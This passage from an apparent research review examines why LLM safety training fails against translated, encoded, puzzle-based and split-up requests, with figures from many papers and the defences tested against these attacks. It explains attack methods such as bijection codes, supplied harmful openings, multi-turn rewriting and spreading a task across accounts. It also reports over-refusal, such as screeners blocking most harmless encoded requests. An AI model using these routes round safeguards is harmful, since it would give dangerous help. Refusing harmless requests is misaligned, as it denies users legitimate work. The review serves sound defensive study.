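If a model already has a refusal mechanism, a repair only needs to make it trigger in more languages, which can take very little data. Some repairs retrain the model, but the one in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* leaves its weights unchanged and uses the paper's classifier to decide, for each prompt, whether to add or remove the harmfulness direction. With 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from each low-resource language, the refusal rate rose from 43.9% to 67.2% on harmful prompts and from about 10% to 12.7% on harmless ones.

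**Reward gap optimization.** Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, start from how strongly a model prefers a safe answer $y_w$ to an unsafe answer $y_l$ to the same prompt $x$. They call this the *reward gap*:

$$\mathrm{RG}=\frac{1}{|y_w|}\log\pi(y_w\mid x)-\frac{1}{|y_l|}\log\pi(y_l\mid x)$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability the model gives an answer, and $|y|$ is the answer's length in tokens. For Llama 3.1 8B the gap was 1.58 in English, so a typical token of the safe answer was almost five times as probable as a typical token of the unsafe one. In Swahili the gap was 0.05, so it was only 1.05 times as probable. Attack success rates were 9% in English and 57% in Swahili, and the other four languages roughly followed the same pattern.

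The training pushes the gap in each target language towards the English gap by minimising the squared difference between them. A further term keeps the model's internal representation of English prompts close to the original. The researchers took 100 English prompts, each with a safe and an unsafe answer, and machine-translated them into Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Arabic, Bengali and Swahili, giving 700 examples. The average attack success rate against Llama on MultiJail fell from 31.91% to 5.98%. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a standard method that trains on the same pairs of answers without a separate reward model, reduced it only to 14.65% and barely changed the Swahili rate. Gemma 2 started safer and improved less, with its rate falling from 10.95% to 6.77%. Scores on general multilingual tests hardly changed.

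Zhao and colleagues counted irrelevant replies as successful attacks, so some of this improvement may consist of confused answers turning into refusals.

**Multilingual consistency loss.** Reward gap optimization still needs translated answers. Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Align Once, Benefit Multilingually*, need only translated prompts. They carry out ordinary safety training in English and add a penalty when the same prompt has different internal representations in different languages. For each prompt, they scale the representations to length 1 and place them side by side in a matrix. The matrix has one *singular value* $\sigma_j$ per language, and these values measure how far the representations spread in different directions. With two languages whose representations are at an angle $\theta$ of up to 90°, the singular values are $\sqrt{1+\cos\theta}$ and $\sqrt{1-\cos\theta}$. At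 right angles both are 1, and when the representations are parallel one is $\sqrt{2}$ and the other is zero. For $m$ languages the penalty is

$$L=-\log\frac{e^{\sigma_1/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{m}e^{\sigma_j/\tau}}$$

where $\sigma_1$ is the largest value and $\tau$ sets how sharply the penalty responds. It is smallest when the representations all lie along one line.

The researchers trained on ten languages, five of them low-resource. The table gives the percentage of safe replies from Qwen2.5 7B.

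| Training | English | Bengali | Swahili | Pashto | Kurdish | Average of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 93.33 | 53.33 | 6.11 | 21.11 | 12.22 | 59.55 |
| English DPO | 99.44 | 70.56 | 7.22 | 30.00 | 17.22 | 66.44 |
| English DPO with consistency loss | 99.44 | 95.00 | 92.78 | 91.11 | 97.22 | 95.94 |

English training alone barely helped in Swahili, but the consistency loss nearly closed the gap. The consistency loss also helped in languages outside the training set. On MultiJail, the average attack success rate in Korean, Italian, Javanese, Thai and Vietnamese fell from 8.06% to 0.51%. The main drawback was that Qwen's accuracy on a multilingual knowledge test fell from 55.16% to 52.66%, though Gemma's rose.

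The gains in Pashto and Kurdish are much larger than the systematic review would suggest, but it isn't clear how much harm they prevented. When Bu and colleagues applied reward gap optimization to Qwen for comparison, only 4.44% of its Swahili replies counted as safe on the test in the table, yet it gave harmful answers to just 0.32% of the Swahili requests in MultiJail. The two tests use different prompts, but such a large difference suggests that many Swahili replies were neither refusals nor harmful answers. The main tests also don't measure whether the retrained models refuse more harmless requests, which is a risk when training moves every language towards the representations that trigger refusal.

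*Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) also reports that safety improved in languages outside its training set, including low-resource ones. The training used four languages, and the tests covered ten.

The simplest remedy is to train on refusals in every language that matters. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* tests whether this is necessary, using RefusEU, a dataset covering 12 European languages. Each example contains a harmful request, a refusal that the model should prefer, and a harmful answer. The researchers started from versions of Llama 3.1 whose refusal direction other developers had removed, so that almost all the safety they measured would come from the new training. They then trained these models using DPO on different mixtures of languages and measured the average attack success rate on 1,400 requests per language.

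| Training data | Examples | Llama 8B | Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 59.38% | 67.93% |
| English only | 2,889 | 2.52% | 5.12% |
| Six high-resource languages | 17,334 | 3.20% | 2.89% |
| All except English | 31,779 | 2.13% | 2.01% |
| All twelve | 34,668 | 3.52% | 0.47% |

Training the 70B model on English data alone left attack success rates of 13.54% in Slovak and 19.80% in Slovenian. Training on all twelve languages cut them to 0.71% and 1.47%. The full mixture had twelve times as many examples, so quantity could explain part of the difference. But training on the six high-resource languages, with six times as many examples as English alone, still left Slovenian at 11.14%, which suggests that training on the language itself matters too.

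The 8B results seem to contradict this, because English-only training did slightly better than the full mixture. However, it also made the model much less likely to answer in the language of the question, with drops of nearly 40% in German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. If the model switched to English when it refused, its low attack success rate is weak evidence that it had learned to refuse in Slovak. Safety also transferred unevenly between languages. An 8B model trained only on English had an attack success rate of 6.16% in Latvian, while one trained only on Latvian had 35% in English. Transfer worked better between related languages, such as Polish and Czech.

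The preferred answer in every RefusEU example is a refusal. The dataset can therefore teach a model to decline in Slovenian, but not when to answer, because it has no harmless Slovenian requests.

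## Why do requests that must be decoded or pieced together get past safety training?

A model that knows Zulu can read a Zulu request directly, so translation mainly tests whether its refusal signal is strong enough in that language. With a cipher or a puzzle, the model must first work out what the user is asking, and the difficulty of doing so depends on where the harmful meaning is.

An *encoded request*, such as the egg question in cipher, is contained in one message, and anyone who knows the rule can decode it mechanically. A reconstruction request, such as the riddle about the hen, can also fit in one message, but the reader has to infer its meaning. The same is true of a logical statement such as "there is a number of minutes t for which a boiled egg has a firm yolk; find t".

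A request can also be spread over several turns of a conversation. The user asks what hens lay, then how people cook it, then how many minutes that takes. The last message means little alone, but the model can read the earlier ones. It can't do that if the user splits a task across separate conversations. Somebody planning a baked Alaska could ask for a sponge cake recipe in one conversation, an ice cream recipe in another and advice on browning meringue in a third, without ever mentioning the dessert.

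These attacks may also work differently inside a model. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, trained small classifiers on the activations of five open models to predict which of 10,800 jailbreak attempts would succeed. The classifiers were right at least 70% of the time on attack methods they had trained on. On a method left out of training, their average accuracy was typically below 70%, and many did worse than guessing. The 35 methods included role play as well as encodings, so this is evidence that jailbreaks in general differ from one another, but not that these four groups are the right way to divide them.

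### Deciding before the request is clear

A language model writes one token at a time, and *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) found that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a reply, a pattern it calls *shallow safety alignment*. The small chat version of Llama 2 began 96.1% of its replies to 330 harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Such openings strongly affect the rest of the reply. The base version, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions, but to only 2.1% when the researchers started each of its replies with an apology and a refusal.

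Why would training stop at the opening? The probability of a harmful answer $h$ to a request $x$ is the probability of its first token times the probability of the rest:

$$\pi(h\mid x)=\pi(h_1\mid x)\times\pi(h_{>1}\mid x,h_1)$$

Training can reduce the probability of a complete harmful answer to zero by teaching the model never to start one, even if the model would always finish one that somebody else had started. Reinforcement learning rarely corrects this, because a model that always refuses immediately never writes the later tokens that a reward model could penalise. When Qi and colleagues supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the chat model produced harmful replies 42.1% of the time, rising to 57.0% when they supplied forty.

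Shallow alignment means that safety training changes the first few tokens of a response most. This would plausibly cause trouble with ciphers and puzzles too, although the study didn't test them. A model reads the whole prompt before it writes anything, so it may recognise an easy encoding at once. With a harder one, it may need to write out the decoding first, and its opening words will be about letters or clues, which give it no reason to refuse. By the time the request appears in plain words, the model is past those first few tokens.

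A model may well detect the harm while it is producing a harmful answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that signs of harmfulness inside a model become clearer as the answer gets longer. These signs are strongest at special marker tokens that the researchers insert into the answer and much weaker in the answer's own words, which may be why the model continues.

Training can teach a model to stop partway through a harmful reply. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama 2 chat model on a mix of ordinary instructions and 256 harmful requests, the latter often paired with replies that began harmfully and then switched to a refusal. Fine-tuning cut the attack success rate from 42.1% to 2.8% when the model's reply was started with five harmful tokens, and from 57.0% to 4.5% when it was started with forty. The model's score on a test of ordinary instructions fell by only about two points.

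These were small models from 2023 and 2024, but *ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still describes current alignment as shallow. It trains the model to write an assessment of the request before deciding whether to comply, which moves the effect of safety training from the opening words of the response to the assessment and the decision.

### A model has to be able to decode the request

As Wei and colleagues' encoded requests showed, a model too weak to decode a request is safe only because it can't understand it, while a more capable model may answer it. *GPT-4 Is Too Smart To Be Safe* (Yuan, Jiao and colleagues, 2023) found the same threshold with CipherChat, a method for holding conversations in cipher. In two classic ciphers, none of GPT-3.5's sampled English replies made sense, compared with 86% and 94% of GPT-4's. GPT-4 gave unsafe replies to 55.3% and 73.4% of the requests about crime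 in those ciphers. In an easier code that GPT-3.5 could partly use, the unsafe rate was 37.2% for GPT-3.5 and 68.3% for GPT-4.

The ciphers were only part of the cause, though. CipherChat surrounded each request with role play and sample unsafe answers. A variant that kept these but left everything in plain English got unsafe replies from GPT-4 70.9% of the time, about as often as the best cipher. When Ahn and Lee (2026), in *PUZZLED*, tried that variant on five models from 2024 and 2025, it succeeded only 2.1% of the time on average.

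Their own attack, which hides key words of a request in word puzzles, succeeded on 88.8% of 520 requests, averaged over the same five models. The rate was lowest for Llama 3.1 8B, at 74.2%, and highest for GPT-4.1, at 96.5%, as we'd expect if solving the puzzle takes ability. The average somewhat overstates the attack's success because it counts only the puzzle type that worked best on each model. A language model scored the replies.

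In *Endless Jailbreaks with Bijection Learning*, Huang, Li and Tang (2024) taught models invented codes within the conversation and adjusted the difficulty by varying how far each code departed from ordinary English. Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini mostly refused when the code was easy and wrote gibberish when it was hard, so the attack worked best in between. More capable models could handle harder codes, and the attack tended to work best on them at higher difficulty. Within a model family, the more capable model also tended to have the higher peak success rate.

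With up to 20 different codes per request, the attack succeeded on 86.3% of 320 requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Eleven older encodings had a combined success rate of 20.9%. People checked every answer that the automatic judge flagged, so these figures are more reliable than most. GPT-4o and the Gemini models were exceptions to the pattern. In the main test, the attack succeeded slightly less often on GPT-4o (59.1%) than on GPT-4o-mini (64.1%). On Gemini models, success kept rising as the codes got easier instead of peaking.

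### Too little training or too much work?

If mismatched generalization explains these results, the attacks work because safety training lacked refusals written in cipher. Huang and colleagues prefer a different explanation, *computational overload*. The model has to translate, compose an answer and check for harm at the same time, and they think translating leaves too little capacity for the check. Their evidence is that scores on a general knowledge test fell steadily as the codes became harder.

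This shows that the codes strained the models, but not that the strain caused the missed refusals. Another of their experiments weakens the case that overload is the whole explanation. They had one copy of Claude 3.5 Sonnet screen another copy's conversations without having to answer the requests. Screening lowered the attack's success rate by only about ten percentage points, from 73.8%. The screener should have had capacity to spare because it had only one job, although it still had to decode the messages. Both explanations are probably partly right.

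As a screener, Claude 3 Haiku cut the attack success rate to nearly zero, but it also blocked 96% of harmless encoded requests. A low success rate can therefore mean that a model recognises harmful requests even when they are encoded, can't decode them, or refuses anything that looks encoded.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) separated these cases in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* by sending four small open models harmful and harmless requests on the same themes. The table shows the percentage of requests each model refused, out of 100 per cell.

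| Model | Harmful, plain | Harmless, plain | Harmful, encoded | Harmless, encoded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92 | 10 | 99 | 99 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 92 | 11 | 91 | 30 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 95 | 16 | 93 | 48 |
| Mistral 7B | 38 | 1 | 91 | 63 |

The four models refused harmful encoded requests at almost the same rate, but Llama refused harmless encoded requests just as often, while Qwen could still tell many harmful requests from harmless ones. In a second encoding, Mistral refused everything because it couldn't read any of it, and Llama refused 59% of the harmful requests and 41% of the harmless ones. Part of the problem was the text around the encoded request saying that a code is in use. This text caused two of the four models to lose the distinction between harmful and harmless requests even when the request itself was in plain English.

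As models improve, their inability to handle encoded requests protects them less. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, applied 28 jailbreaks, 19 of them ciphers, to multiple-choice questions, mostly in biology. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, while Claude Opus 4.6, at its maximum thinking setting, lost 7.7%. In the transcripts they examined, Opus 4.5 decoded several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not. The questions measure how well a model performs under a jailbreak, not how often it agrees to help with harm. Still, if models failed to refuse mainly because decoding overloaded them, models with this much spare capacity should be getting better at refusing.

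### Do a foreign language and a logical form add up?

An attacker can both translate and disguise a request. Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter (2025), in *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?*, tested this on six models in ten languages. They turned harmful requests into logical expressions in English, then translated the words in each expression but kept its logical structure. The table shows the percentage of unsafe replies to 200 requests in three of the languages.

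| Model | English, plain | English, logic | Bengali, plain | Bengali, logic | Swahili, plain | Swahili, logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.0 | 61.0 | 8.0 | 63.0 | 5.5 | 62.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 1.5 | 8.5 | 6.0 | 29.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 11.5 | 80.0 | 44.5 | 50.5 | 17.0 | 12.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 2.0 | 59.5 | 15.5 | 55.5 | 39.5 | 32.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.0 | 74.0 | 54.0 | 30.5 | 45.0 | 42.0 |
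| Llama 3.1 70B | 13.5 | 66.5 | 38.0 | 44.5 | 33.0 | 58.0 |

Combining translation with logical form usually doesn't work better than using either alone. Llama 8B gave unsafe replies to 74% of the logical expressions in English and 54% of the plain requests in Bengali, but only 30.5% of the logical expressions in Bengali. Across all six models and the nine languages other than English, the logical attack was more successful than in English in only 12 of 54 cases. For the four open models in Bengali, Swahili and Telugu, putting a translated request into logical form lowered the rate of unsafe replies in 8 of 12 cases.

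The capability threshold probably explains this. A model that reads Bengali poorly may manage a plain question but not a formal expression with Bengali words in it. The unsafe rates leave out the share of invalid replies, so some replies that seem safe are probably just confused. The results also depend on wording, and replacing words in the expressions with synonyms often changed the unsafe rate a lot. Qwen 7B's unsafe rate for logical expressions in Telugu was 19.0% on these requests but 77.7% on AdvBench.

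Sonnet 4 is the main exception. Neither Swahili nor logic alone raised its unsafe rate, but together they raised it to 29.5%, and the result on AdvBench was similar. No Swahili speaker had checked the automatic judge's labels. However, the unsafe rate also rose in Spanish, from 4.0% for plain requests to 19.0% for logical ones, and a native speaker had checked a sample of the Spanish labels.

The researchers also tried a different attack, which combines rules against refusing with text optimised to produce a compliant opening. With this attack, translation helped far more against the two commercial models. GPT-4o's unsafe rate was 15.0% in English and 82.0% in Bengali, and Sonnet 4's was zero in English and 47.5% in Swahili. The open models were already so vulnerable in English that translation often made the attack weaker. Qwen 7B's rate, for example, fell from 99.0% in English to 58.0%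 in Telugu.

Atil and colleagues also tested two defences, one of which was to prompt the model to check its own reply for harm. This cut GPT-4o's unsafe rate for logical expressions in English from 61% to 20%, and Sonnet 4's in Swahili from 29.5% to 2%. It helped weaker models much less, and made some less safe. Qwen 7B's unsafe rate for plain English requests rose from 11.5% to 27.5%.

Their other defence was a classifier that reads each reply to decide whether to block it. They trained it only on Qwen 7B's replies to plain requests and measured it with the *F1 score*, which combines the share of flagged replies that are unsafe with the share of unsafe replies that the classifier catches. A perfect classifier scores 1. The best versions scored 0.87 on replies to the logical attack and 0.89 on replies to the other attack, but only 0.68 on other models' replies to plain requests. Some of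 this gap arises because the same rate of false alarms lowers the score more when few replies are unsafe. All the test requests were harmful, so neither defence's effect on harmless requests is known.

### Requests split across conversations

When a user splits a harmful task across conversations, even a model that decoded every message perfectly would find nothing to refuse, because no single conversation contains the harmful request. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) explains why this creates a dilemma for a service that judges each request separately. Ordinary users ask for the same pieces, so blocking a piece may harm one of them, and allowing it may give an attacker something the task requires.

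The service can instead keep a history of requests and look at them together, but it has to group them correctly. If it merges requests from unrelated people, harmless ones can look harmful. For example, three strangers who ask about sponge cake, ice cream and meringue would look like one person making a baked Alaska. If it splits one attacker's requests across several histories, the attack can get through, and an attacker can cause this by using several accounts that the service has no way to connect.

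Grouping related requests helps when it's possible. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) found split tasks much harder to detect than ordinary jailbreaks, especially when the attacker mixed in harmless questions, but a monitor that kept each user's past requests consistently beat one that judged each request separately. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (2026) proposes searching a larger bank of past queries for related ones when the pieces share no visible history.

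*Magnet* (2026) generated traffic from split-up requests with nine commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol. An expert divided each harmful goal into parts, and each part was handled in a fresh conversation. The whole goal never appeared in any model's context, so the model could not have uncovered it by reading more carefully. The problem is therefore closer to a hidden purpose than to a disguised request.

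### Which of these attacks still work in 2026?

Well-known encodings have nearly stopped working on some of the best-defended models. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) sent 7,826 harmful requests to Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 in six fixed disguises, including encodings, ciphers, splitting within a message and role play. An attempt counted as a success only if at least four of five judge models agreed. Of the 46,956 attempts on each model, 80 succeeded against Opus 4.8 (0.17%) and 17 against Fable 5 (0.04%). Even if each of the 80 successes came from a different request, trying all six disguises on Opus 4.8 would have worked for at most about 1% of the requests.

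An attack in which another model kept rewriting the request after seeing the replies did much better, with success rates of 8.5% against Opus 4.8 and 5.0% against Fable 5. In Franco's successful examples, the attacking model changed the pretext for the request and didn't encode it.

Less familiar codes may still get past safety training, since *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports cipher jailbreaks that worked on GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. However, a working example doesn't show that an attack is reliable. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) looked for jailbreaks that succeed on more than 75% of requests in at least one field, such as chemical weapons or hacking. They built 1,500 combinations from 67 techniques, including encoding and translation, and found none that met this standard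 on GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 or Claude Fable 5.

Hundreds of combinations met the standard on two other leading models. Of 1,000 random combinations, 63 did so on Grok 4.5 and 18 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of 500 that an expert put together, 385 did so on Grok 4.5 and 231 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The near-zero rates for Claude therefore don't apply to every current model. But each combination used at most one encoding or similar transformation along with other techniques, so these figures don't show how much the encoding contributed.

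*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Anthropic's account of the filters around its models, reports that the previous generation of filters was vulnerable to reconstruction requests, which scatter a harmful request through harmless text. *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (2026), which hid requests in tasks such as literary interpretation, argues that low failure rates on direct requests can mask a broader weakness.

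Attacks over several turns still work well against models with few defences. *Feyospace-v1* (2026) describes three open models trained for cybersecurity, which were tested without the extra filters that a commercial provider would add. Two of the models gave harmful help on 10% and 12% of single-message requests, but when the attacker could adapt over several turns, the rates for all three were between 87% and 96%. In *ADVERSA* (2026), a much smaller test of commercial models, attackers succeeded in two of five conversations with Claude Opus 4.6 and one of five each with Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. Three of those four successes came in the first round, before the attack had extended over several turns.

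## Does stating the user's intent first make a model safer?

A simple way to use a model's ability to decode a disguised request is to have it write the request down before replying. *Intention Analysis Makes LLMs A Good Jailbreak Defender* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2024) had models state the user's intention in one turn and answer in the next.

Their method, *Intention Analysis*, consists only of instructions, so a developer can add it to a finished model without retraining. The first instruction asks the model to identify the "essential intention" of the user's message, with a focus on safety, ethics and legality, and to hold off answering. The second asks it to answer with that intention in mind and to keep strictly to its safety rules. In symbols,

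$$R_1=M(s,a,q),\qquad R_2=M(s,a,q,R_1,b)$$

where $M$ is the model, $s$ is the developer's standing instructions, $q$ is the user's message, and $a$ and $b$ are the two added instructions. An undefended model just produces $M(s,q)$. Given the riddle about the hen, $R_1$ would be something like "the user wants to know how long to boil an egg", and $R_2$ would be the number of minutes. "Intention" here mostly means the underlying request, although models often mix in guesses about the user's purpose.

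The researchers tried the method on seven models from 2023, using up to five attacks. Three of the attacks wrap a request in role play or a fictional scenario, and a program optimises the other two. The table shows average attack success rates. Self-Reminder is a rival defence that tells the model to behave responsibly, without an analysis step or a second turn.

| Model | No defence | Self-Reminder | Intention Analysis |
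|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGLM 6B | 72.5% | 21.9% | 2.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 23.5% | 1.0% | 0.03% |
| Vicuna 7B | 79.0% | 48.0% | 2.9% |
| Vicuna 13B | 82.1% | 49.8% | 1.1% |
| MPT 30B | 70.0% | 51.3% | 8.3% |
| DeepSeek 67B | 60.0% | 5.4% | 3.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 4.0% | 0.8% | 0.2% |

The average fall across these seven models is 53.1 percentage points. The final version of the paper puts it at 48.2.

The scoring probably overstates the method's benefit a little. For most of the attacks, the researchers counted a reply as safe if it contained a phrase from a fixed list, which includes the words "illegal" and "unethical". A model told to consider ethics and legality will probably use those words more often, even in a reply that goes on to help. But GPT-3.5 judged the replies to DAN, a set of 1,560 role-play prompts, and the attack success rate there also fell sharply, from 48.4% to 3.4% for Vicuna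 7B. At the best cut-off, human annotators agreed with GPT-3.5 on 93% of the undefended replies they checked and 99% of the defended ones. So the effect is real, at least for these models and attacks.

### Is it the intention or the second look?

Intention Analysis adds three things to an ordinary exchange: an instruction that mentions safety, a statement of the user's intention, and an order to follow the safety rules. Any of them could have caused the fall in successful attacks.

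Zhang and colleagues replaced a growing share of the stated intentions with a placeholder before the second turn, and the attack success rate on DAN varied by no more than about ten percentage points. Even with every intention masked or random, the models remained safer than with no defence. The researchers compare this to a finding that the format of examples in a prompt matters a lot, while wrong labels do little damage. The comparison may well be right, but it undercuts the idea that the model refuses because it has spelled out the request, since a masked intention gives the model no new information about the request.

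Changing which model writes the intention also makes little difference. When Vicuna 13B wrote the intentions for Vicuna 7B, the success rate fell from 2.9% to 1.9% on DAN and rose from 0.3% to 0.6% on SAP200, another set of scenario prompts.

The researchers report that most of the models recognised intentions 100% of the time, but they counted a success whenever the first reply opened with the set phrase "The essential intention of the query is". They add that, in their experience, a model that opened this way went on to analyse the intention correctly. One of their own examples casts doubt on that. The prompt told ChatGLM to clear residents out of a neighbourhood by any means necessary. ChatGLM opened with the phrase but misread the intention, describing a demolition that ensured "the safety and well-being of the residents". It still correctly refused. A perfect score on this measure doesn't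 guarantee safety either. Vicuna 7B and MPT both scored 100%, but on SAP200 the attack success rate was 0.3% for Vicuna and about 19% for MPT.

The reminder to be safe could account for much of the gain from Intention Analysis in some models. Self-Reminder alone gained 54.6 points on DeepSeek, compared with 56.3 for Intention Analysis, and 22.5 on Llama 2, compared with 23.5. On the two Vicuna models, it achieved only about 40% of the gain. Vicuna learned to chat by imitation, without reinforcement learning from human preferences, so it may have had a weaker tendency to refuse for a reminder to trigger.

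Having a model review its answer after writing it isn't enough to make it safe. On SAP200, Vicuna 7B still gave harmful answers to 53.2% of the requests when it had to check its own answer for harm, and to 49.0% when it had to correct the answer, compared with 0.3% with Intention Analysis. The timing may explain the difference, since Intention Analysis makes the model examine the request before it has written anything harmful.

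Intention Analysis may help by changing how the reply begins, whatever intention the model states. Many jailbreaks dictate the reply's opening, and the method's first turn imposes a different one, which gives the attacker less control over the format. In the published Vicuna examples, the model already declines in the first turn, so the second turn only has to repeat the refusal. This could explain much of the benefit, because a reply's opening strongly affects the rest, as in the work on shallow alignment. It would also fit the results of merging the two turns into one. A single instruction to consider the intention and then answer worked as well as two turns for Vicuna 13B, but it left ChatGLM at 39.0% on SAP200, compared with 6.1% for two turns and 45.8% for no defence.

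Jailbreak success rates fell gradually as the share of correctly stated intentions rose, so stating the intention does help somewhat. But most of the prompted method's benefit probably comes from the extra turn and the reminders.

### The test on translated and encoded requests

Zhang and colleagues also tested the defence on GPT-3.5 with translated requests from MultiJail, with and without a role-play jailbreak, and with requests encoded using several versions of CipherChat. They report that the defence remained effective in Thai, Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, even with the jailbreak, and that it made GPT-3.5 significantly safer against CipherChat. The paper shows these results in a chart, without exact rates.

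The CipherChat result is weaker evidence than it looks because the improvement may be mostly against CipherChat's role play rather than its ciphers. The version that the researchers call the most effective is in ordinary language, so the model has nothing to decode, and GPT-3.5 could barely use the harder ciphers. The researchers left out the smaller models because too many of those models' replies to such requests were invalid.

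GPT-3.5 could read many of the translated requests, so its results are more relevant, but the way they were scored is a problem. The researchers say they used phrase matching for every safety test except DAN, and a list of English phrases can't detect a refusal in Bengali unless somebody translates the reply first. The added instructions are in English and ask for an English opening. If they also led GPT-3.5 to reply in English more often, the list would have caught some refusals it would otherwise have missed, and the defence would seem to work better than it did.

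### Training a model to state the intention

Prompting relies on the model's existing ability to identify intent. In *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs*, Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2025) instead trained this ability with a method they call *Intent-FT*.

The researchers started with 100 jailbreak prompts, each paired with the plain harmful request behind it. A separate teacher model received both versions and wrote a short piece of reasoning that led from the disguised prompt to the plain request, followed by a safe reply. The model in training received only the disguised prompt and learned to produce the reasoning and the reply. To keep it from treating every prompt as an attack, the researchers added five harmless examples for each harmful one, also with a stated intent. At test time, a marker at the end of each prompt triggers the model to begin with the intent.

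The table shows the attack success rate on 100 harmful requests. An attack succeeded on a request only if a GPT-4.1 judge gave a reply the top harmfulness score. In the rewriting attack, another model revises the request based on the replies, with 15 attempts in parallel for up to three rounds. The nested story is a fixed template, and the optimised ending is a template with a string of characters that a program keeps adjusting. In the last attack, the attacker supplies the first words of the reply. "Safety training" means extra fine-tuning on plain harmful requests with safe replies.

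| Model and attack | No defence | Self-Reminder | Intention Analysis | Safety training | Intent-FT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, rewriting | 88 | 48 | 32 | 98 | 19 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, nested story | 49 | 5 | 0 | 37 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, optimised ending | 90 | 82 | 17 | 92 | 7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, supplied opening | 41 | 14 | 10 | 23 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, rewriting | 99 | 97 | 89 | 100 | 22 |
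| Qwen2.5 7B, nested story | 63 | 11 | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, optimised ending | 99 | 96 | 92 | 94 | 49 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, supplied opening | 56 | 32 | 36 | 61 | 3 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, rewriting | 98 | 74 | 60 | 96 | 40 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, nested story | 86 | 0 | 0 | 69 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, optimised ending | 63 | 36 | 48 | 48 | 0 |

Prompted Intention Analysis stopped the nested story completely, which agrees with most of the earlier results on that template. It did far worse against an attacker who keeps trying, and barely helped on Qwen. It did worse than a plain reminder against the optimised ending on GPT-4.1 mini, although that test used the one-turn version. Intent-FT did better than prompting in nearly every row, but the optimised ending still worked on 49% of requests to Qwen, and rewriting worked on 40% of those to GPT-4.1 mini.

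The comparison for the optimised ending may also favour Intent-FT. The attack normally adjusts the ending's characters to make a compliant first word more likely. Because an Intent-FT model always begins with the intent, Yeo and colleagues had to steer the attack by whether the reply contained refusal phrases. That signal is cruder, so an attack designed for this defence might do better.

The study left out CipherChat because that attack succeeded less than half the time even with no defence. This is a sensible way to save effort when looking for the hardest attacks, but it leaves the study with no results for encoded requests. The study has none for translated requests either.

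### How much of Intent-FT is the intent?

Intent-FT's training data includes disguised prompts and stated intents, while the data for the safety-trained models in the table includes neither. The gap between the columns could come from either difference.

An experiment in the paper's appendix comes closer to separating them. The researchers fine-tuned a pretrained Llama, not yet trained to chat, on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful ones, with and without stated intents. The version with intents was much harder to jailbreak by rewriting prompts and refused fewer harmless requests, and the two versions scored almost the same on reasoning tests. If both versions saw the same disguised prompts, this is good evidence that stating the intent itself helps. It is not clear that they did, because the paper also describes the comparison as similar to the plain safety training.

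Another experiment varied the number of harmful examples from 0 to 100 while keeping 500 harmless ones. With no harmful examples, the model learned to state an intent before every reply but remained easy to jailbreak. About 60 were enough for robust protection. So stating an intent doesn't protect the model by itself. In Intention Analysis, by contrast, the format alone seemed to help a lot even when the intentions were masked. The two results are compatible if the format mainly helps when the surrounding instructions still mention safety.

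But Intent-FT also includes safety reminders. Its standing instruction is to understand the intentions behind a prompt "before giving a safe and harmless response", and to follow safety and ethical guidelines. The researchers attribute the model's low over-refusal partly to not prompting it about safety standards, which is hard to reconcile with that instruction.

The best evidence that the content of the intent matters comes from a test in which the original models were given intents written by Intent-FT models. Yeo and colleagues took rewritten prompts that had already jailbroken the original models and added to each the intent that an Intent-FT model had written for it. The attacks then succeeded much less often on Llama and almost never on GPT-4.1 mini, though neither had been trained to use such text. Qwen benefited less, perhaps because its original safety training was weaker. The result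 would be more convincing with a control that added irrelevant text, because any change to a carefully tuned prompt might stop it from working.

The intents also contain more than a neutral restatement of the prompt. The researchers designed them not to label a prompt as safe or harmful, but one published example describes an apparent attempt to "bypass content moderation" and obtain a harmful article, so a model that reads it also receives a judgment that the request is harmful.

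In another published example, a prompt asked for a detailed account of breaking into a company's network, supposedly for a novel. Qwen with Intention Analysis correctly identified the underlying request, accepted the storytelling purpose, and answered. The Intent-FT model identified the same request but called the novel a disguise, declined to give the method, and offered help with the plot. Neither model could verify whether the user was writing a novel. Intent-FT had learned to give the stated purpose less weight, which is more a policy for doubtful cases than an insight into the user.

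### What happens inside the trained model

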